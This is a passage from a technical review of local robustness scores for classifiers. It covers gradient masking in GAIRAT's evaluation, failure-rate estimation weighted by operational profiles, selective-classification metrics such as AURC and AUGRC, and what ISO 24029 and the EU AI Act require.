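| PGD, 20 steps | Zhang and colleagues | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of five starting points | Zhang and colleagues | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps, logits × 10 | Hitaj and colleagues | 52.6% | 43.9% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of five starting points, logits × 10 | Hitaj and colleagues | 50.0% | 43.3% |

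The change lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy under the 20-step attack by almost ten points, but it made the attack weaker against standard adversarial training. A fair comparison uses the strongest attack on each network. Robust accuracy is then 46.1% for standard training and 43.3% for GAIRAT, so GAIRAT goes from 7 points ahead to about 3 points behind. The 3-point gap is less certain, because Hitaj and colleagues retrained GAIRAT but took the 46.1% from the original paper.

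Hitaj and colleagues attribute the earlier result to gradient masking, the same problem that made CLEVER overestimate margins. The attack pushes the image towards each rival class in proportion to that class's probability, so scaling up the logits can help by directing more of the push towards the nearest rival. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0, the nearest rival has 0.8 and eight others have 0. The nearest rival then receives only 22% of the push, and the rest goes towards classes that are much harder to reach. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the nearest rival's share to 99.7%. This would matter most for a network whose logits are close together, but Hitaj and colleagues do not report whether GAIRAT's are.

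Running ordinary PGD for longer would not have exposed the problem. Hitaj and colleagues report that even 200 very small steps barely reduced GAIRAT's robust accuracy.

The re-evaluation is also limited because Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks. They mention that a version of GAIRAT trained on additional images had reached 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, but this figure is inconclusive because extra training images may improve robustness by themselves. Zhang and colleagues concede that their method defends very well against PGD but not equally well against every attack.

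The weighting may have caused the failure. Images that withstood all ten steps had almost no influence on training, so the network could lose robustness on them as long as PGD still failed. GAIRAT then used PGD again to decide which images were safe. A different attack could have checked for this loss during training, for example by recomputing κ with scaled logits on a sample of images every few passes and comparing the two counts.

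## Can local scores be combined into a failure rate for the classifier?

A manufacturer deciding whether to put a classifier into a vehicle needs to know how often it will be wrong in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes calculating this failure rate from local scores. The method divides the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often the classifier is wrong in each cell, and weights each estimate by how often inputs fall in that cell.

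The weights come from the operational profile, a software engineering term for the distribution of inputs that a program receives in use. The same program can have different failure rates for different users, because an error causes failures only for users whose inputs trigger it.

### The weighted sum

With m cells, the failure rate is

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of that cell's inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

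λᵢ resembles the flip probability, but it counts wrong predictions instead of changed ones. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* overlooks this difference when it treats "reliability" as another name for the average probability that predictions stay the same. On that measure, a classifier that always answers "dog", an example from Zhao and colleagues, would score 100%.

Here is the sum for three invented cells.

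| Cell | Share of use | Share the classifier gets wrong | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 |

The rarest cell, C, supplies about three quarters of the failures, so the accuracy of the estimated failure rate depends on how well the user knows C's share of inputs. If C's share were 0.10 and A's were 0.65, the failure rate would be 0.0232. If they were 0.02 and 0.73, it would be 0.0072. A log of 100 inputs is too short to estimate C's share precisely, since it will contain about five inputs from C, give or take two.

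The same weights can guide debugging. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that searching for flips without considering the operational profile wastes effort, because many of the flips found will almost never occur in use.

### From data to cells

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a square with sides of length 1. The calculation works as follows:

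1. Divide the square into cells smaller than the gap between the classes in the data. Here the cells have sides of 0.004, which makes 62,500 of them.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps.
3. Give each cell a true class. If it contains labelled points of one class, use that class. If it is empty, run the classifier on random points in the cell and use the class it predicts most often.
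4. Classify random points in each cell and count how many do not get its true class. If a cell contains labelled points of different classes, set its λᵢ to 1 as a precaution.
5. Add up the weighted shares, and use their variances to calculate an upper confidence bound.

The empty cells are a serious weakness because the method takes their labels from the classifier it is testing. Suppose cell C is empty and the classifier gets 80% of it wrong. With two classes, the wrong class wins the vote, so the method estimates λᵢ as 0.20 instead of 0.80. The estimated failure rate is then 0.0132, while the real one is 0.0432. If the classifier gets the whole cell wrong, the method estimates λᵢ as 0.

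Zhao and colleagues assume that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell, and they concede that this is a strong assumption if the classifier does badly in some regions. With more than two classes, the assumption doesn't guarantee that the correct class wins the vote in each cell. For example, with ten classes, a classifier that is right on 20% of a cell beats random guessing, but a wrong class could still win the vote with 30%.

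They tested the method on the Siemens data and on two other artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Test error | Estimated failure rate | Published 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the robustness of these networks. But their method assumes that the data represent how the classifier will be used, and if they do, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. On the sparse data, the method's estimate and the test error differ by a factor of almost ten. The voting probably explains much of this gap, since sparse data leave more cells empty. The gap is smallest for the dense data, which fits this explanation.

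The upper bounds are also too low, unless the listed variances are really standard deviations. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the published bounds match the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variances. Taking the square root of those variances first gives bounds of about 0.88%, 1.56% and 0.80%.

Even the corrected bounds would assume that the errors in different cells are independent, which Zhao and colleagues admit is hard to justify. For the Siemens data, the bumps had a width setting of 0.2, or 50 cells, so a chance surplus of data points in one area raises the weights of thousands of cells together. The variances in the formula also don't account for the possibility that a cell has the wrong label.

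### How large a cell can be

A large cell may contain several true classes. To justify the size of their cells, Zhao and colleagues rely on *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. In that paper, data are r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. A ball of radius less than r then cannot contain examples of two classes.

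The table shows the smallest distance found between training images of different classes, again measured as the largest difference in any single input value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual size of attack | Smallest distance between classes (2r) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Zhao and colleagues write that r is normally three to seven times the usual attack size. On the first three datasets, that is the ratio for the full distance, 2r, so r is only about 1.5 to 3.7 times the attack size, which is still large enough for neighbourhoods of the usual size. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) applies the same distance to tests with corrupted inputs.

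The smallest distance is fragile, though, because it can only shrink as more data arrive, and one labelling mistake can reduce it to zero. SVHN contained a duplicated image with two different labels, and Yang and colleagues had to remove three of its 73,257 training images to get the distance of 0.094. They also note that they measured the datasets and not the underlying distribution, which may contain closer pairs that are too rare to appear in the data. Zhao and colleagues suggest monitoring r as new labelled data come in and redrawing the cells if it changes.

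A gap between real images also doesn't guarantee that everything within r of an image keeps its class. The later version of the method uses a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, where r is about 0.37. Within that radius, Tramèr and colleagues could alter 21% of digits automatically, and 26% by hand, so that people saw a different digit. The assumption of one label per cell is therefore false at that size, though the effect on λᵢ may be small because random noise would very rarely produce such an image.

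### Too many cells for images

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so dividing each pixel's range in two would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10) and can reconstruct the image from those numbers. They divided this compressed space into cells and tested only those with the highest estimated use.

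Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replaced these cells with a sample of balls. They reconstruct images from the dataset, surround each reconstruction with a ball of radius less than r, and estimate the share of the ball that the classifier gets wrong. The failure rate is the weighted average

λ ≈ Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

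where wᵢ is the estimated density of use at image i. The two versions give very different answers.

| Network | Test error | Estimate, Zhao and colleagues | Estimate, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 3.65% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | – | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.5% | 23.4% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | – | 9.7% |

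The ordinary MNIST networks in the two papers have identical training and test errors, but their estimated failure rates differ by a factor of 77. A failure rate of 0.047% would mean about five errors on the 10,000 test images, but the network made 235. It misclassified 0.51% of even its training images.

The weights are probably part of the reason. If the dataset reflects how the classifier is used, common kinds of image already appear in it more often, so every image should have the same weight. Weighting by density counts their frequency twice. Suppose cells A, B and C are equally large and a dataset has 700, 250 and 50 images from them. Multiplying these counts by the cells' shares of the dataset (0.70, 0.25 and 0.05) reduces C's share of the total weight from 5% to less than 0.5%, and the estimated failure rate from 0.0132 to 0.0029. Dong and colleagues also calculated equally weighted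 averages, which were higher than the test error for both ordinary networks.

On CIFAR-10 the estimated use was more even, so the double counting matters less. The likely problem there is that the method adds more noise than most cameras produce. It draws points uniformly from a ball of radius 0.1, so every input value can change by up to 25 brightness steps, independently of its neighbours. The reconstructions are also blurrier than the originals, which may cause further errors.

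This affects which network a user would choose. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has the lower estimated failure rate, 9.7% compared with 31.5%, but makes almost twice as many errors on the test images. It is the better choice if images in use are as noisy as the points in the balls, but not if they look like the test images. Dong and colleagues accept that natural variation, such as changes in lighting, may not be uniform and that users need to justify the distribution they choose.

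They also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle, a ground robot that recognises traffic signs, and CORONET, a decision tree that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. For CORONET, the estimate agreed with one from 100,000 ordinary Monte Carlo samples. This tests the sampling, but not whether the predictions matched patients' outcomes.

### Labelling a sample instead

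A direct way to estimate the failure rate is to have people label a random sample of inputs from operation and count the classifier's errors. If the true failure rate is 0.0132, an estimate from 1,000 labels has a standard error of 0.0036. This method needs only a representative sample and correct labels. It needs no cells, separation distance or noise model, because the sampled inputs already contain whatever noise occurs in use. Both papers nevertheless doubt that any existing method with weaker assumptions is as rigorous as theirs.

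Estimating the failure rate from a labelled sample takes many labels. If a sample of n inputs contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labels. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as enlarging the test set with new cases around each original. This does not remove the need for more labelled inputs, because a million noisy copies of 1,000 images are still evidence about only those 1,000 images.

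*Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) points out that when a classifier is accurate, most of the labelling effort goes on inputs it got right. DeepEST, from *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), instead selects likely errors more often and corrects for this when calculating the accuracy. In tests with four networks and three datasets, it gave accurate estimates and generally found many more errors than existing sampling methods.

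Across the three cells, an ordinary random sample of 1,000 inputs has about 50 from C. Taking about 330 from A, 370 from B and 300 from C instead, and weighting each cell's result by its share of use, reduces the standard error from 0.0036 to 0.0021. An ordinary sample would need about 2,900 labels to be as precise.

Local scores could help estimate the failure rate by showing which inputs to sample more heavily. A poor score would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it, as long as the user knows each input's chance of selection. In the cell method, by contrast, an error in a local estimate carries directly into the failure rate. *DeepSample* (2024) warns that heuristics such as PACE, which groups similar inputs and picks representative ones, don't guarantee an unbiased estimate. A robustness score would also have to guide the sampling better than confidence does, and confidence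 has been hard to beat at finding errors.

### When usage is uncertain or changes

With a separate error rate for each cell, the user can recalculate the failure rate when the operational profile changes, without labelling new data. If the cells' shares of use shift to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the failure rate rises to 0.0426. This assumes that the error rate within each cell stays the same. The same method works with a few broad groups of inputs, whose error rates can come from labelled data.

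Recent work on language models uses this weighted sum with types of task as the groups. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) cites the method of Zhao and colleagues. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. GPT-4o's expected score is 87% for a user with nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second, and 59% for a user with the opposite mix. Such mixes are assumptions until someone measures which tasks users actually do.

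*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates the shares from a usage log and treats them as uncertain, using the imprecise Dirichlet model. This model in effect adds s imaginary inputs to the log and lets them fall in any group. With s = 2 and a log of 70, 25 and 5 inputs from A, B and C, the estimated failure rate ranges from 0.0130 to 0.0169, depending on which groups the two imaginary inputs fall in. This range doesn't account for chance variation in the log, which is larger.

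Local estimates could also serve as a starting point that operational data then correct, which is one purpose Zhao and colleagues intended. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) combines earlier evidence about a vehicle's classifier with its observed performance. To be cautious, it considers a set of prior beliefs and reports the one that least supports the safety claim. A set of priors that took the MNIST estimate of 0.047% at face value would not be cautious enough.

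In 2025, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* still described how to get from local robustness to claims about a whole system as an open question. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have compared the cell method's estimates with failures counted in use.

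## What evidence is needed before a score is relied on?

A high AUROC in a published test does not show that a score will work in a particular hospital or vehicle. The classifier and its inputs will differ from those in the test, there may be attackers, and somebody has to act on the flags. The table lists, in order, the steps a user should take before relying on a score and the mistake each one prevents.

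| Step | What to do | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name the target: changed predictions or wrong ones | Using a score that finds flips to look for errors |
| 2 | Check the estimate against a trusted reference on the same model | Trusting a cheap estimate that fails on this model |
| 3 | Justify the perturbation from the conditions of use | Measuring robustness to changes that never occur |
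| 4 | Fix the threshold on separate data | Reporting results for a threshold tuned to the test cases |
| 5 | Compare with confidence at equal computing cost | Paying for a score that adds nothing |
| 6 | Repeat under distribution shift and by subgroup | Missing failures that an average hides |
| 7 | If attackers exist, test inputs crafted to score well | Trusting a score that an attacker can raise |
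| 8 | Measure the whole workflow, including the reviewers | Assuming that a flagged error is a corrected error |

### The target and the reference

The first step is to decide whether the score should detect wrong predictions or predictions that an attack can flip, because only a test for wrong predictions needs the true classes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) also puts goals and metrics before the choice of tests in its overview of robustness testing. Ngnawé and colleagues report AUROCs of up to 0.98 for finding predictions that an attack can flip. A clinic looking for wrong diagnoses would have to measure separately how well the score finds them.

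The reference for step 2 depends on the score. For average-case robustness, it could be computed from 10,000 noisy copies of each input. For the input margin, it could come from a strong combination of attacks, or from formal verification if the network is small enough. The check has to use the user's own classifier, because the logit margin failed on two of 32 networks.

A user should repeat the check after retraining the classifier or moving it to different hardware. ISO (2025) points out in a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks that such a move can change the numerical precision of the calculations.

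### Realistic changes

Under the same draft, developers should describe the type, variability and intensity of the changes they expect, and justify the description. They can start from the intended use and break it down, for example into weather, lighting and road conditions. They can also start from failures recorded in the field, which may reveal changes nobody had thought of. ISO requires each change to be tested separately where possible, along with meaningful combinations.

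Among other data, the draft recommends minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the respect under test. A hospital could collect such pairs by scanning a few hundred patients twice. In part 2 of the same series, ISO (2023) notes that repeated images of one patient are never identical, because the patient's position, the lighting and the noise vary slightly. If the classifier changes its prediction for 4% of the real pairs but the user's noise model predicts 1%, the noise model assumes too little variation.

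However, two scans taken an hour apart would not show the effect of an ageing scanner, so the hospital would need other data for that.

### How common fragile predictions are

Suppose 500 of 10,000 predictions, or 5%, are fragile according to the reference method. A detector that needs little compute catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the others, which would be a good result compared with the logit margin tests. It flags 475 fragile predictions and 1,900 others, so only 475 of its 2,375 flags, or one in five, are correct.

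In general, if a share π of predictions is fragile, and the detector flags a share s of those and a share f of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The next table keeps the detector the same and changes only how common fragile predictions are.

| Fragile predictions | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 1,000 | 83% |
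| 30% | 2,850 | 1,400 | 67% |
| 5% | 475 | 1,900 | 20% |
| 1% | 95 | 1,980 | 5% |

FPR@95 is 20% in every row, and the AUROC could also be the same throughout, so the problem doesn't show up in either measure. Published tests tend to resemble the upper rows. On the most robust CIFAR-10 network that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, between 24% and 32% of images were vulnerable, and Zhong and colleagues counted 42% of CIFAR-10 images as weak. A user whose classifier faces only mild noise may be closer to the lower rows. With 5% of predictions fragile, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 20% to 5% for even half of the flags to be right.

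Rarity also makes the threshold harder to set. One simple method is to collect 59 fragile cases and set the threshold at the highest score among them. If conditions stay the same, there is then a 95% chance that the threshold will catch at least 95% of future fragile cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If 5% of predictions are fragile, the user must run the reference method on about 1,200 inputs to find 59 fragile cases. The method can also cause many false alarms, since a single fragile case with an unusually high score determines the threshold.

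Spot checks of the unflagged predictions are not an adequate substitute. In the example, only 25 of the 7,625 unflagged predictions are fragile, so a random sample of 300 would contain about one fragile prediction.

For error detection, the user can choose a threshold that meets a target error rate among the accepted predictions. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does this for identifying molecules from mass spectra, then checks on held-out data that the error rate stays within the target. It also reports the share of predictions accepted, since even a useless score could meet the target if almost every prediction were rejected.

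Using two scores makes it easier to overestimate how well a system performs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates systems that use two scores, each with its own threshold, and takes the result from the best pair of thresholds at each share of accepted cases. Adding a second score therefore can never make the result worse, which is why the paper calls its measure an optimistic bound. A user who wants to know whether robustness improves on confidence should choose both thresholds on one set of data and measure the errors on another.

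### A fair comparison with confidence

Estimating average-case robustness from 100 noisy copies of an input takes 100 extra runs of the classifier. A user could also average the confidence over those runs, which did better than counting changed predictions in the image experiments described earlier. A fair test therefore compares the robustness score with averaged confidence or an ensemble that uses the same amount of computation, and also with ordinary confidence, which needs no extra runs.

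Most such comparisons use the AU-ARC or the AURC, which is one minus the AU-ARC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that both give too much weight to errors with high scores.

The reason is that an error with a high score stays in until almost everything else is gone. With N predictions ranked from highest to lowest score, an error at position i affects every set of kept predictions that has i or more members. It lowers the AU-ARC by

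(1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N).

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an equivalent formula. With 20 predictions, an error in first place has a weight of 0.180, one in tenth place 0.038, and one in last place 0.0025. An error in first place therefore counts nearly five times as much as one in tenth place. With 10,000 predictions, an error in first place counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle.

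This can make a worse system look better. Here are three invented systems with ten predictions each.

| System | Positions of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AU-ARC (higher is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| B | 5, 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

C makes more errors than A and ranks them worse, but it has a higher AU-ARC because none of its errors is at the very top of its ranking.

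On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that the AURC favoured a score based on Monte Carlo dropout over one from DeepGamblers, a method that trains a network to abstain, even though the DeepGamblers score came with higher accuracy and a better ranking. The DeepGamblers network made 446 errors, and a handful with very high scores were mostly responsible for its worse AURC. Those images were ambiguous or had wrong labels. If an image has the wrong label, a correct and very robust prediction counts as a high-scoring error. The few highest-scoring errors are therefore worth checking by hand before comparing AU-ARCs.

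The last column of the table is the measure that Traub and colleagues propose instead. The AUGRC is the share of all predictions that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over all thresholds. The AURC divides the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted predictions, which can be very small, while the AUGRC always divides by the total. For a classifier with accuracy a and a large test set,

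AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

With an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.80, this is 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023. Averaged over all thresholds, 2.3% of inputs end up as accepted errors. The formula also shows that improving either the accuracy or the ranking, while keeping the other fixed, always improves the AUGRC. It is half the probability that, of two random predictions, either both are wrong or one is wrong and outranks a correct one. (Traub and colleagues leave out the "half" when they explain this.)

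When Traub and colleagues replaced the AURC with the AUGRC on the benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues used to compare 13 scores, the three best scores changed on five of the six datasets. The small differences in AU-ARC between robustness and uncertainty scores may be just as sensitive to the choice of measure.

The AURC's heavy weighting of errors among the top-ranked cases makes sense for someone who will automate only the most reliable tenth of decisions, but that user would learn more from the accuracy at a 90% rejection rate. In one experiment in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a method had a favourable average because it did well when it kept 50% to 70% of cases, but it was worse than another method at 80%.

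Tied scores and pooled predictions can also distort a comparison. Scores that take only a few values, such as label stability, produce many ties. *ShiftGuard* (2026) handles this by using the error rate expected if the tied cases were in random order, so the result doesn't depend on how the file was sorted. Researchers may also pool predictions from several versions of a classifier, each trained on different parts of the data. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that the pooled AURC can differ appreciably from the average over the versions, because the versions' confidences are on different scales. Logit margins would be even harder to pool, since their scale varies so much between networks.

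### Subgroups and new conditions

If a subgroup has 50 of the 1,000 fragile predictions in a test, a detector can miss all 50 and still catch 95% overall. Each group that matters therefore needs its own test result. The method with 59 fragile cases would take about 1,200 inputs per group if 5% of the group's predictions are fragile.

Rare classes are a particular concern. In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict frost in Poland from eight weather variables. Frost occurred in 1% of cases, so a model that never predicted frost would be 99% accurate. On the test data, the network's F1 score was 1.00 for days without frost and 0.51 for days with frost.

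They then tested the stability of the explanations, which list how much each variable contributed to a prediction. They altered the inputs either by adding independent random noise or by moving each input slightly towards a typical data point nearby. The explanations were less stable under random noise, and the difference was larger for frost. The experiment doesn't show whether the predictions would behave the same way. But random noise can create combinations of weather that never occur, so a user should check whether unrealistic changes to the inputs are making the rare class look more fragile than it is.

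The mix of groups can also change after deployment. ISO's draft gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women that ends up with 80% male speakers. The draft requires developers to keep collecting representative data during operation and to test the classifier against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

### Inputs crafted to score well

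Where attackers exist, the score also has to be tested on altered inputs. For each test input, the tester should search within the distance an attacker could use for a version that is misclassified but scores above the threshold, then report the share of inputs for which the search succeeds. The search should include attacks that differ from those used to build the score, because GAIRAT looked strong only against the attack used in its training.

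An attacker may also try to fill the reviewers' queue by sending thousands of harmless inputs with low scores, and the operator might respond by lowering the threshold. A test of the system should therefore include a sudden rise in flags.

### What happens after the flag

In the earlier example of 10,000 predictions, 500 of them fragile, if the classifier is wrong on 30% of the fragile predictions and 2% of the others, it makes 340 errors in total. If the false alarms are no more likely to be wrong than other robust predictions, the 2,375 flagged cases contain about 180 of those errors. Reviewers will see about 12 correct predictions for every wrong one, and they won't see the other 160 or so errors.

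Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they correct 80% of the errors they review but wrongly overturn 3% of the correct predictions they review. They then remove 144 errors and add 66, so the total number of errors falls from 340 to 262. At two minutes per case, the review takes 79 hours, or about an hour for each error avoided. If reviewers wrongly overturn 6.6% of the correct predictions, they add as many errors as they remove.

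The outcomes to measure are the number of errors left after review and the time reviewers spend. The accuracy-rejection curve includes neither, because it drops the rejected predictions.

ISO's overview defines a field trial as a trial of a new system in the actual situations it is intended for, possibly with a restricted group of users. A useful trial would randomly split cases into groups, using robustness scores to choose which cases to review in one group and confidence in another, with the same number of reviews in each. A third group with no review would show whether reviewing helps. Each group would need about 7,500 cases to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the final error rate fell from 3.4% to 2.6%.

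Past records are a cheaper source of evidence, but they leave out part of the workflow. Of the four medical studies that Traub and colleagues cite as examples of rejecting doubtful predictions, three have titles that describe them as simulations or retrospective analyses. Such studies can use the decisions doctors made at the time, but not show how carefully the doctors would have looked if they had known a computer had flagged the case, or that four out of five flags were false alarms.

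### Comparing a score with its neighbours' scores

Even a well-tested score can be wrong for a particular input. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an input's score against the scores of similar inputs. The score measures how robust an explanation is. To calculate it, the researchers make about 100 slightly altered copies of the input, rank the features by importance for the original and for each copy, and average the correlations between the rankings. A value near 1 means that the explanation hardly changes.

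The check uses scores calculated in advance for a validation set. For a new input, it finds the most similar validation inputs, usually seven, and averages their scores. With a threshold of 0.80, there are three possible results:

1. If the input's own score and the neighbours' average are both at least 0.80, the input counts as robust.
2. If its own score is at least 0.80 but the neighbours' average is lower, it counts as uncertain, and a person should look more closely.
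3. If its own score is below 0.80, it counts as non-robust, whatever the neighbours' average.

On the eight datasets tested, between 1.2% and 26.5% of inputs counted as uncertain.

Applying this check to predictions would require replacing its score with one such as average-case robustness. Vascotto and colleagues discard every altered copy whose predicted class differs from the original's, and they choose the size of the alterations so that at least 95% of copies remain. This makes sense for comparing explanations of the same prediction, but it removes the changes in class that a robustness score for predictions has to count.

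The validation also did not test the neighbour check, because its comparisons used only each input's own score, without the neighbours' average. Vascotto and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset and looked at whether the networks disagreed more often about inputs with low scores. On a set of credit records, the networks disagreed on 44% of low-scoring inputs and 18% of high-scoring ones. On a set of dried beans, the figures were 4.4% and 4.7%. Agreement does not prove that a prediction is correct either, since three networks can make the same mistake.

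For input margins, geometry gives one case in which neighbours are certainly informative. If two inputs x and x′ have the same predicted class, then

d(x) ≤ d(x′) + ‖x − x′‖,

because moving from x to x′ and then across the boundary also changes the class. Suppose an attack suggests a margin of 10 brightness steps for x, but a neighbour 3 steps away has a margin of 2. The true margin of x is then at most 5, so the attack must have missed a closer flip. With exact margins this could never happen, and the neighbours would add nothing. The inequality is also of little use when neighbours are far apart. CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 54 steps apart, and images of the same class are probably seldom close enough to help with margins of around 8 steps.

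To justify the check for predictions, someone would need to show that uncertain inputs flip or turn out wrong more often than robust inputs whose own scores are the same. Otherwise the neighbours add no information beyond the input's own score. Reliably telling an error rate of 10% among uncertain inputs from one of 6% among robust inputs would take nearly 500 uncertain cases. In the census data that Vascotto and colleagues used, 71 of the 1,000 test inputs (7.1%) were uncertain. At that rate, the test would need more than 6,000 inputs.

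### What standards and the law require

The ISO 24029 series contains the most specific official texts on neural network robustness. The 2021 overview gives background but sets no requirements. Part 2, the 2023 standard on formal methods, states that a proof about one test input does not extend to other inputs. Its stability criterion must hold across a whole stated domain, not just for a set of examples.

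Part 2 also assumes that the user knows the expected output. Its example of a local property starts with an image that the network has already correctly classified as a car. During operation, nobody knows whether the prediction is correct, and a wrong prediction can also be proven not to change.

Part 3, the draft on statistical methods, could still change before publication. ISO recorded the close of voting on 28 April 2026. The draft requires developers to set a threshold before the assessment and to justify it. One kind of test measures how far performance drops under difficult conditions, and another counts how often the output changes when it should not. Both give a result for a whole set of test cases.

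A local robustness score for a single prediction could be used to trigger a handover to a human operator. Under the draft, handing over is an acceptable way to achieve robustness, and the assessment can then focus on whether the system detects the right moments to do so. The evidence would be the measured accuracy of the score as a trigger. No clause in the draft makes a high score for one prediction sufficient evidence by itself.

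The draft sensibly recommends estimating the input margin from gradients and extreme value theory, as CLEVER does, only for comparing models, and not as an absolute measure. Even these comparisons may be unreliable if one of the models has masked gradients. The draft is less careful about entropy, treating low entropy across all predictions as a sign of robustness. Han and colleagues found only a weak correlation between softmax probabilities and average-case robustness in ordinary networks, so a developer who followed this suggestion could mistake an overconfident network for a robust one.

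Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also applies to whole systems, and requires high-risk ones to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not mention scores for individual predictions, so a company that uses such scores would still have to show that the whole system meets the requirements.
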